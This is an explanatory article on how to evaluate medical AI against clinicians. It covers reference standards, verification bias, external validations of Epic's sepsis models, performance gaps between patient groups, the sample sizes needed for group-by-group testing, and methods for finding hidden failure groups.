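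Researchers often count untested people as healthy. Under that assumption, all 20 of the AI's extra flags would count as false alarms. *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency* makes this assumption about men with clear prostate scans who had no biopsy, and describes it as a common limitation of such studies.

Selective testing can also make an AI look better than it is. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of thyroid nodules, explains that a tissue diagnosis generally exists only for nodules that surgeons removed. If an AI is developed and tested on those, its data include few of the harmless nodules that doctors only monitor, so it may do worse in an ordinary clinic.

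Some studies use a weaker test for patients who seem healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels with dye. The researchers waited to see whether the other 74 developed signs of a clot, so a clot that dissolved unnoticed would have counted as no clot.

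Statisticians can estimate the number of missed cases by testing a random sample of the people whom doctors cleared. But *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that such corrections fail when there are few missed cases, as in screening. If 10 of 10,000 cleared people have cancer, testing a random 500 of the 10,000 will usually find one cancer or none. The estimate would then be 20 missed cancers or none, instead of the true 10.

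### Judging by what happened to patients

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues published a study of knee osteoarthritis that used patients' own reports of pain as the standard. Black patients reported much more pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on the pain scale. The usual X-ray grades of severity, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, explained only 9% of the gap. Anyone who trusted those grades would conclude that most of the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

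The researchers trained an AI on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a radiologist would give. On X-rays from other patients, its predictions explained 43% of the racial gap in pain. The AI used only the images, so something visible in the knee seems to account for pain that the grades miss. It also predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it was probably not just detecting race. In a test based on radiologists' grades, the AI's predictions would have counted as errors on knees where the grades missed the cause of pain. An AI trained on grades that understate illness in one group can also learn to understate it.

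Pain is an imperfect standard as well. The AI's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it was using. In their simulation, using the AI's measure of severity raised the share of Black patients' knees that would qualify for replacement from 11% to 22%. Only a trial could show whether those operations would relieve the pain.

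*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; journal version 2022) came closer to measuring benefit. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 visits to one US hospital's emergency department and trained a model to predict whether testing a patient would reveal a blocked heart artery. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk and left many with high predicted risk untested. About 1% of tests led to treatment in the lowest tenth of predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth.

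Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not assume the model was right about the untested patients. The doctors had seen how these patients looked and often had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which the model lacked. When the researchers added ECGs, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients who had one. The doctors had therefore been right to discount some of the model's warnings.

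But the doctors left too many high-risk patients untested. Among the untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days, whereas under clinical guidelines a risk of 2% is high enough to consider testing. Many high-risk patients had not had an ECG, which suggests that nobody suspected a heart problem.

These outcomes show that the patients were at high risk, but not that testing would have helped them. To examine that, the researchers compared shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die in the following year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Patients as a whole did no better. Arrival times are not truly random, and the shifts could have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were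 or how skilled the staff were. However, a generally better shift should have helped other patients too.

A standard based on outcomes still involves some judgement, because somebody has to decide which outcome to record. In their slides for a talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan ask whether an AI for heart attacks should predict a blood marker of heart damage or a change on the ECG. The two do not always identify the same patients.

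### What a hospital can do with a disagreement

The easiest step is to ask a third expert who does not know which opinion came from the AI. This is ethical whenever the patient can safely wait for the answer. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) compared how well an AI and staff extracted facts from stroke patients' records. The researchers sampled 20 disagreements for each of eight facts and sent them to two senior stroke physicians and four medical students, whose votes they weighted by expertise. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians recalculated a small number of answers where the old and new labels differed most. If this exposed a systematic mistake, the researchers also corrected similar cases that no physician had reviewed.

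A third opinion works well if one side overlooked something that any expert would recognise on a second look. It works much less well if the AI detects something that experts do not. A second radiologist who used the standard knee grades would probably have sided with the first. The third opinion may also depend on which expert gives it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines but agreed little on which of an AI's warnings were meaningful. Extra reviews also take time. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, warn that replacing one of two radiologists with AI may simply shift the work to settling disagreements.

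A further test can show that all the experts were wrong. An ECG and a blood test are cheap and safe enough to offer to every patient whose risk of a heart attack is in dispute, but a biopsy needs stronger grounds. In the invented example, the 20 people whom only the AI flagged had a 40% risk, well above the 10% threshold of the earlier patient with a lung mass. A real hospital would not know their risk in advance, so it could start with a scan, then offer biopsies to those whose scans still looked suspicious. Testing everyone whom either the AI or the experts flag can be expensive. In one German simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, this rule could have raised the share of women recalled after a mammogram from 13% to as much as 25%.

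Follow-up costs less, especially if the hospital can link its records to a cancer registry, but the answer may take years. Waiting is reasonable when the disease is slow or when nobody yet has good reason to trust the AI. The prostate study proposes a silent deployment of its AI, in which doctors don't see what it flags. If the AI's extra flags keep proving right, hiding them becomes hard to defend, so the hospital should decide beforehand what result would end the silent deployment. Follow-up can also mislead when treatment changes the outcome. Once a growth is removed, nobody can learn whether it would have become dangerous.

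Randomly assigning disputed cases gives the strongest evidence of who is right. The hospital acts on the AI's judgement in half of them and on the clinician's in the other half, then compares how the patients do. This is ethical only if informed doctors are unsure which judgement is better, both choices are acceptable care, and patients agree to take part. It would be unethical, for example, to randomly send home people who may be having a heart attack when a quick test could show whether they are.

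Randomising only the disputed cases also requires far fewer patients than randomising everyone, because the other patients would get the same care either way. Suppose the AI and the clinician disagree about 5% of patients, and 20% of those patients do badly if the hospital follows the clinician, compared with 10% if it follows the AI. A trial would need about 400 disputed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the hospital would find that many among about 8,000 patients. If 2% of the undisputed patients also do badly, a trial that randomised everyone would need about 32,000. Clinicians would have to record their opinions before seeing the AI's, or some of the disagreements would disappear.

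### When the clinician and the AI agree

A low override rate does not prove that a hospital's AI is accurate, because two tests can agree and both be wrong, as the FDA guidance warns. In Jung and colleagues' study, the AI and the radiologists agreed about 350 of the women with a new cancer, and both were wrong about 145 of those 350.

An AI trained on doctors' labels can learn the doctors' mistakes, and the doctors will then agree with the AI when it repeats those mistakes. Automation bias can also lead a clinician to agree with a wrong answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

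High agreement with clinicians, like high accuracy, is easy to achieve when problems are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine 100 AI-written notes, five of them unsafe. A checker that passes every note would agree with clinicians on 95 of the 100, and so would a checker that catches all five unsafe notes but raises five false alarms.

Adding a second AI as the checker does not solve this. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric advice system in which AI models were asked to pass or fail the system's answers. The models passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, and they agreed with one another more than with the physicians. The physicians may have been wrong about some answers, but the models' agreement is poor evidence of that if the models share the same weaknesses.

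Abou Mrad and colleagues and the FDA guidance both describe checking a random sample of cases where the clinician and the AI agree, as well as cases where they disagree. Suppose they agree about 9,500 of 10,000 patients and are both wrong about 190 of those. Reviewing all 500 disagreements would find none of the 190 mistakes, while checking 500 random agreements should find about ten, provided the check can detect what both missed. It would rarely be ethical to biopsy people whom both consider healthy, so a hospital would have to check them with blinded review, low-risk tests and follow-up.

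## Why performance differs between patient groups and hospitals

A hospital can use a random check to find out how many mistakes it is missing, but those mistakes often cluster in one group of patients, or appear when the hospital installs software that worked well elsewhere. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that different causes may need different remedies. For example, collecting more photographs of dark skin would not fix a blood-oxygen sensor that gives wrong readings on dark skin.

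### Too few examples of a group

Training adjusts an AI to reduce its errors across all the examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. If a group makes up 2% of the cases, raising its error rate by 20 percentage points adds only 0.4 points to the overall error rate.

In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin-disease algorithms on 656 photographs of growths that pathologists had diagnosed. One algorithm caught 69% of the malignant growths on light skin but only 23% of those on dark skin. Further training on photographs of varied skin tones closed the gap, which suggests that a lack of dark-skin photographs in the original training data was a large part of the cause.

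Hospitals may have too few images of small patient groups. *FairGen* (2026) describes a system that tries to make training fairer by generating artificial medical images, guided by physicians' choices about which ones show the right anatomy. On three outside image collections, the system did better on some measures of fairness than on others.

### Labels that understate need

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help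 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Fixing the problem required a different label rather than more data, because the program already predicted costs well for both groups. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients, but this gap shrank by 84% when the researchers and the developer tried predicting a mixture of cost and health instead. The knee X-ray grades were a similarly flawed label, because they missed the causes of Black patients' pain.

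### Measurements that err by group

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen saturation of a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can affect the result. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared pairs of oximeter readings and blood samples taken within minutes of each other. When the oximeter showed an apparently safe saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% for about 12% of readings from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients.

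An AI that uses these oximeter readings will underestimate how ill some Black patients are, even if its developers had plenty of examples. If a hospital also relies on the oximeter to decide who was seriously ill, the reference standard will contain the same error. The remedy is a better device, and in January 2025 the FDA proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people, with a wider range of skin tones.

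### Signs of the hospital instead of the disease

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained an AI to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH's. Recognising where an image came from was therefore a good way to guess the diagnosis, and the researchers showed that an AI could identify the source almost perfectly.

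Given one new patient with pneumonia and one without, both from the original institutions, the AI gave the patient with pneumonia the higher score 93% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50% on this measure, called ranking accuracy here. Scoring patients only by the institution their X-ray came from would have achieved 86%. On X-rays from Indiana, where the institution was no help in spotting pneumonia, the AI's ranking accuracy fell to 82%.

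A shortcut like this improves the AI's score at the hospitals whose data it was trained on, so developers can find it only by testing the AI elsewhere, and many don't. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that 27 had tested their AI at an outside centre. Accuracy at the outside centres was a median of 6.4 percentage points lower.

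### A different mix of patients

An AI can also do better at one hospital than another because patients with and without the condition are easier to tell apart there. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a sepsis warning system silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Its ranking accuracy was 89% across all 198,494 visits. But in two-thirds of those visits, the emergency department treated the patient and sent them home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, ranking accuracy was only 75%.

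The mix of patients also complicates comparisons by race. The system's ranking accuracy was 92% for Black patients and 88% for white patients, but sepsis was less common among Black patients (2.1% of visits, compared with 3.3%), and Dutta and colleagues found that performance varied with how common sepsis was. The gap in accuracy therefore may not mean that the system works better for Black patients. Ranking accuracy also does not measure whether a single alert threshold misses more cases in one group.

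University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of an older version of the same system across more than 800,000 visits to nine other hospitals. The software did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because very ill patients without sepsis can look much like patients who have it.

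### The Epic sepsis model

Both of those studies tested software from Epic, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals. The first version of Epic's sepsis model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested this version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when the paper was published.

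Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model's ranking accuracy was 63% in Michigan, compared with the 76% to 83% given in Epic's own documents. The model raised an alert for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Clinicians would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one case. Only 7% of all patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not treated in time by clinicians.

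Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains part of the discrepancy in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified past sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also treated the moment a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

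*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the model depended on clinicians by calculating its accuracy at Michigan three times, each time using only the scores available before a certain point.

| Scores counted | Ranking accuracy | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any time before the patient left hospital | 87% | 79% |
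| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% | 38% |
| Before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis as well | 47% | 20% |

The model did no better than guessing on the last measure, partly because some of its inputs, such as antibiotic orders, were things clinicians do once they suspect an infection. Such inputs depend on local habits, so the model's accuracy would differ between a hospital whose doctors order antibiotics at the first suspicion and one whose doctors wait for tests, even if their patients were identical.

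Epic objected that the 2021 study left out the local tuning the model needs before use, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This objection defends the model, but it also makes the model's published accuracy less useful to a hospital that has not tuned it.

### The revised version

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems that had each tuned it locally. Its ranking accuracy ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version on the same patients. The new version's accuracy was still 80% to 90% when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians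 showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

Differences between hospitals remained, though. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more patients.

At those settings, 13% of Michigan's alerts would be correct, compared with 20% at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan, which should make more of its alerts correct, but the model would also raise false alarms for 17% of Michigan patients without sepsis, compared with 4% of MetroHealth's. With MetroHealth's false-alarm rate, about 39% of Michigan's alerts would be correct.

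Performance also depends on how quickly a hospital runs blood counts. The new model needs one to make reliable predictions in the first hour of a visit. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left them out. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases, it catches only about 42% of all cases. At Emory, where this group was 10% of patients with sepsis, the figure is about 54%. A hospital could shrink this group by running blood counts faster, without changing the AI.

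The new version outperformed the old one at every site and threshold. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

### Why removing race does not remove the problem

The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input. The costs it predicted already reflected unequal spending, so leaving out race did not remove that inequality from its predictions. Leaving out race would not correct an inaccurate oximeter reading either.

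An AI can also work out a patient's race from other data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of AIs to detect disease on chest X-rays. They then froze each one and found that the features it had learned could also predict a patient's age, sex and race, although nobody had trained the AIs to do this. Radiologists are far worse at making these predictions.

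An AI could contain demographic information without using it, but the AIs whose features revealed more about patients' demographics also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between age groups.

Removing all demographic information can be a mistake if some of it is medically relevant, as sex is to the risk of breast cancer. A hospital that stops recording race can also no longer check whether its AI works equally well for patients of different races.

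### When a fair model moves to another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tried training methods designed to make AI fairer. Some gave more weight to the groups on which the AI did worst, and others penalised it for learning features that revealed which group a patient belonged to. These methods worked on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training images. For example, standard AIs missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than another, and the fairer methods closed that gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

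The AIs' fairness at the first hospital often did not carry over to others. The researchers tested the AIs on X-rays from other hospitals in the US, Spain and Vietnam, looking at 16 combinations of a disease and a demographic feature. AIs that were more accurate at the first hospital were also more accurate elsewhere. But in five of the 16 combinations, the AIs that were fairer at the first hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, the relationship between fairness at the first hospital and fairness elsewhere was weak.

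The 2023 preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* gives an example. An AI trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A fairness test at Stanford could not have predicted that the rate would rise more for women.

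A developer who has to choose an AI before seeing the next hospital's patients can improve the odds of fair performance there by choosing the one whose features reveal the least about patients' demographics. On average across many tests, this led to smaller gaps between patient groups at other hospitals than choosing the AI with the smallest gap on the developer's own data, but it doesn't guarantee fairness at any particular hospital.

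When the AIs' error rates were more equal between groups, their calibration was often less equal, so a predicted risk of 20% could correspond to different actual risks in different groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* argues that no AI can perform perfectly in every setting, and that any method of correcting bias relies on assumptions about what caused it.

Developers have been slow to act on such findings. Only 11 of the 78 fetal ultrasound studies checked for differences between groups of mothers. Five of the 11 found accuracy gaps of more than five points, by body weight, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. None of the 78 tested a remedy on new patients as they came in.

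### The same case, different advice

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same case twice and changing only the description of the patient. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 emergency department cases, collecting about 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate.

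An AI can give different advice to different patients without being biased. A patient's sex or ancestry can change which diseases are likely, so a good doctor might order different tests too. Income is harder to defend as a reason, because it may affect whether a patient can pay for a scan but not whether the scan is medically necessary.

The way a patient writes can also change a model's answer. Another 2025 study, by Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues, added typing errors, extra spaces, or anxious and uncertain phrasing to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. Across four models, such changes increased the likelihood of advice to manage the problem at home by about 7% to 9%. The models also made more errors for women, even after the researchers removed references to gender.

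Someone who writes poorly in English could get worse advice from a model, even if the model knows nothing about their background. A hospital could reduce this problem by having software first rewrite each message in a standard form, but the rewriting might remove an important detail.

Companies have since replaced many of the models in these two studies, so the effects may now be larger or smaller. The method is cheap enough for a hospital to repeat on whatever model it plans to use. It shows when a model's answers are inconsistent, but someone still has to decide which of the two is right.

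### The AI's gap and the clinicians' gap

Clinicians treat groups unequally too, and AI often learns to do so from their records. In 2024, Matthew Groh and colleagues showed photographs of skin diseases, without patient histories, to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. The dermatologists named the right disease 38% of the time and the primary care doctors 19%. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

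That is far smaller than the 46-point gap for the algorithm that Daneshjou and colleagues tested, but the two figures come from different photographs and tasks. A fair comparison would give the same cases to the AI and to the clinicians who would otherwise decide, then report both sets of results for each patient group.

The choice between an AI and clinicians should depend on how well each performs within each patient group, as well as on the gap between groups. Suppose an AI detects a disease in 95% of group A's cases and 85% of group B's, while clinicians detect 80% and 78%. The AI's gap is ten points and the clinicians' is two, but the AI is better for both groups. Relying on the clinicians would narrow the gap but miss more cases in both groups. In the earlier hypothetical hospital, however, the AI did worse than the clinicians in group B, so using it there would harm that group.

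An AI's advice can also change how much clinicians' accuracy differs between patient groups. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, suggestions from an AI designed to be fair made doctors more accurate overall, but they improved primary care doctors' diagnoses more for light skin than for dark skin. A hospital that keeps clinicians involved in AI-assisted decisions therefore needs results by patient group for the final decisions as well as for the AI.

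Few studies measure performance gaps between patient groups for both the model and clinicians. The 2026 test of Epic's new model compared it with clinicians and, separately, checked its performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, finding no major differences beyond those due to how common sepsis was in each group. But the published comparison with clinicians did not break down the results by group, so it cannot show whether the model would narrow or widen clinicians' existing gaps.

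The study's definition of sepsis makes those gaps harder to see because it included only patients for whom clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Suppose groups A and B each include 100 people with sepsis, and clinicians eventually recognise 90 cases in A and 70 in B. If the model flags 60% of the recognised cases and 20% of the others, an audit of recognised cases would show 60% sensitivity in both groups. Its true sensitivity would be 56% in A and 48% in B. The audit also wouldn't show the 20-point gap in how often clinicians recognised sepsis, unless someone reviewed the records of patients who weren't treated for it.

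## How to test for differences between groups before use

A hospital can use a disaggregated evaluation to look for performance gaps between patient groups before an AI affects anyone's care. It first chooses the groups, a measure, and the smallest gap that would change its decision. It should make these choices before it sees any results, because with 20 groups and five measures to pick from afterwards, almost anyone could find a comparison that supports the answer they wanted. The hospital then tests the AI and its own clinicians on the same patients, reports each result with a margin of error, and makes its decision.

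### Choosing the groups and the gap

The best reason to test a group is a known way the AI could fail it. If an AI uses pulse oximeter readings, the hospital should compare the AI's performance across skin tones, preferably by measuring skin tone, because recorded race is only a rough guide to it. If the developer trained the AI on images from one make of scanner, the hospital should compare the AI's performance across makes. The international STANDING Together project recommends naming such groups in advance, with help from published research, specialists and people with relevant personal experience (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*).

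The measure should match the harm the hospital most wants to avoid. For a sepsis alert, the right measure is usually sensitivity at the threshold the hospital will use. How much a gap matters depends on how many patients it affects and how badly. If the AI misses five more cases per 100 than clinicians do, and a group has 200 cases a year, ten more people in that group go undiagnosed each year. That might be tolerable for a slow disease such as retinopathy, but not for sepsis.

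Suppose the hospital requires the AI's sensitivity to be less than five percentage points below the clinicians'. In one group, it is four points lower, with a confidence interval from 11 points lower to 3 points higher. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true gap could be twice the limit, so the hospital has not shown that the AI is good enough for this group. To show that, the whole confidence interval would have to be within the limit. The MASAI trial set a similar requirement for interval cancers.

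### How many patients a test needs

Only people with the disease count towards sensitivity. If the true figure is about 90% and the hospital wants to know it to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, the number it needs is

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139

At 1% prevalence, finding 139 people with the disease would require testing about 13,900 people from that group. The table gives the numbers for other questions. The last two rows assume 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real gap of that size four times in five.

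| Question | Patients with the disease | People tested at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Is sensitivity 90%, to within 10 points? | 35 | 3,500 |
| Is sensitivity 90%, to within 5 points? | 139 | 13,900 |
| Is it 90% in one group and 80% in another? | 196 in each group | 19,600 in each group |
| Is it 90% in one group and 85% in another? | 683 in each group | 68,300 in each group |

About six in a thousand women who attend breast screening have cancer, so a sample with 139 cancers would need about 23,000 women from the group. If the group makes up a tenth of those who attend, the programme would have to screen about 230,000 women, more than twice as many as MASAI analysed. Specificity is much easier to measure because nearly everyone tested is healthy.

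A hospital can save time by collecting past cases from its records. But those are mostly cases that clinicians recognised, which makes the clinicians look better than they are.

Testing the AI and the clinicians on the same patients also saves time, because each patient counts in both halves of the comparison. If the AI finds 90% of cases, clinicians find 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 196 patients with the disease are enough in total. The number is smaller if they tend to miss the same difficult cases. If clinicians also miss seven of every ten cases the AI misses, for example, about 118 patients are enough. The clinicians should be the people who would otherwise make the decision. If a rural clinic compares the AI with a visiting professor, it will not learn whether using the AI would help or harm its own patients.

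### Testing many groups at once

A test at the usual 5% significance level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference in performance. If a hospital tests 20 independent groups and the AI works equally well in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The figure will differ in practice because real groups overlap, as when the same patient is old, female and diabetic.

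The standard correction is to require stronger evidence for each group, by testing at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This brings the chance of at least one false alarm across all the groups back to about 5%. But with 196 patients in each group, it also lowers the chance of detecting a real ten-point gap from 80% to about 41%. The correction is therefore a poor choice if missing a dangerous gap is worse than investigating a false one.

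A hospital can usually do better by treating a difference in the first test as a warning and retesting only the groups that showed one, on new patients. A false alarm has a one-in-20 chance of appearing again in the second test. The hospital should also test the few groups with a known reason for concern separately from the long list of others, so that adding groups to the list does not make real differences in those few harder to detect.

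Small groups produce the most extreme results by chance. If the AI's true detection rate is 90% in every group, the chance that it finds six or fewer of the ten cases in a given group is 1.3%. Among 20 such groups, the chance that at least one has a result that low is about 23%.

Partial pooling reduces this problem by estimating each group's sensitivity as a weighted average of its own result and the overall result, with less weight on the group's own result when the group is small. Suppose the average sensitivity is 90% and groups typically differ from it by about five points. The average then counts for about as much as 40 extra cases, 36 of them found by the AI. A group in which the AI found 6 of 10 cases gets an estimate of (6 + 36) ÷ (10 + 40), or 84%. A group in which it found 240 of 400 cases gets 63%, close to its own result of 60%.

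The 84% estimate is reasonable if the small group resembles the others. But if the AI finds only 60% of that group's cases, pooling hides most of the failure, and the patients affected are those the hospital knows least about. A hospital should therefore not pool results for a group with a known reason to differ, such as dark-skinned patients when the AI uses oximeter readings. When it does pool, it should report the unpooled results as well.

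### Why the measures can disagree

An AI can treat two groups equally on one measure and unequally on another, even if it makes no avoidable mistakes. For example, an AI might check scans for a sign that appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. These rates are the same in both groups, but the disease is four times as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
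|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Of those, people the AI flags | 180 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Healthy people the AI flags | 80 (10%) | 95 (10%) |
| Flagged people who have the disease | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

The AI has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but its positive predictive value differs. To equalize the predictive values without missing more disease, the AI would have to cut group B's false alarms from 95 to 20, and the scan does not contain the information to do that.

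Calibration conflicts with equal sensitivity too. A calibrated AI would estimate a 69% risk for flagged people in group A and 32% for those in group B. If doctors treat anyone whose estimated risk is above 50%, they will treat 180 of the 200 people with the disease in group A and none of the 50 in group B. The AI could avoid this by assigning every flagged person the combined risk of 56%, but that is 13 percentage points too low for group A and 24 too high for group B.

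The unequal treatment may be better for group B. A 50% threshold means that an unnecessary treatment is as bad as a missed case, and treating all 140 people flagged in group B would mean 95 unnecessary treatments and 45 useful ones. Giving them a second test would probably be better than either choice.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that even the best possible predictor, built on plentiful and representative data, usually performs differently in groups whose health differs. A performance gap therefore does not prove that the AI is unfair, and closing it may require making predictions worse for some patients.

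They suggest adding a controlled comparison, which compares the group with the whole population after reweighting the population to match the group in some respect, such as age. Suppose an AI finds 92% of cases in younger patients and 80% in older ones, whatever their sex. If three-quarters of the women with the disease are older but only a quarter of the men are, the AI will find 83% of the women's cases and 89% of the men's. Once the comparison uses the same mix of ages, the gap disappears, so age explains it.

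But a gap can be avoidable even when a controlled comparison explains it. The AI may do badly with older patients only because its training data included few of them, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that such a comparison cannot distinguish this from cases that are hard for any predictor. Explaining the gap also does not help the women whose cases the AI missed.

Both kinds of comparison can fail when the data leave out some patients and the researchers don't know why. The earlier sepsis audit had this problem because it included only recognised cases.

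Those deciding whether to use an AI can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing it with clinicians within each group. Both are assessed on the same patients, so differences in age or prevalence between groups cannot give either an advantage.

### Groups that nobody named

So far, the hospital has tested only the groups that somebody thought of. Data can also contain important groups that are not labelled, a problem that *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls "hidden stratification".

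One remedy is to have an expert label finer types of disease in the test images. Such labels showed that a hip-fracture AI with an overall sensitivity of 98% found only 90% of subtle fractures. This method works only for types the expert thinks to label.

An expert can also look through the AI's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist who did this with an AI for detecting collapsed lungs noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AI's ranking accuracy was 94% for cases with a drain and 77% for cases without one. It had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worse on the patients who still needed treating.

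Software can also search for clusters of similar images on which the AI often errs. It compares images by turning each one into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists. In the collapsed-lung images, a simple search produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. The same method found almost no useful clusters in X-rays of bones and joints.

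Later tools do better but still miss many failures. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their tool, Domino, on 1,235 problems where they knew a model did badly on a particular group. The problems used everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the groups, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained chest X-ray AIs to fail on chosen groups and then searched for those groups. When the AI was weak on X-rays taken from the side, and the search software could read the recorded camera position, 91% of the top images in the best cluster belonged to the weak group. When the cause was wrong labels in the training data, a search using images alone did no better than listing all the AI's mistakes. These figures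 overstate how well the search would work in a hospital, because the researchers made the weak group a fifth of the test images and reported whichever cluster matched it best, and a hospital would not know which cluster that was.

Someone then has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed clusters of everyday photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe the kind of photograph on which the AI failed. When the researchers tested the descriptions on more photographs that matched them, the AI did at least 20 points worse for 61% of the descriptions based on clusters, compared with 35% of those based on a random set of errors. Descriptions that fitted most of a cluster were no more likely to be right than the others, and all three people who saw a cluster agreed about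 it only a quarter of the time. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, but a plausible pattern could also mislead them.

Searching for groups on which an AI fails can create false patterns. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A tool that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, which would make it seem that the AI is always wrong about such photographs.

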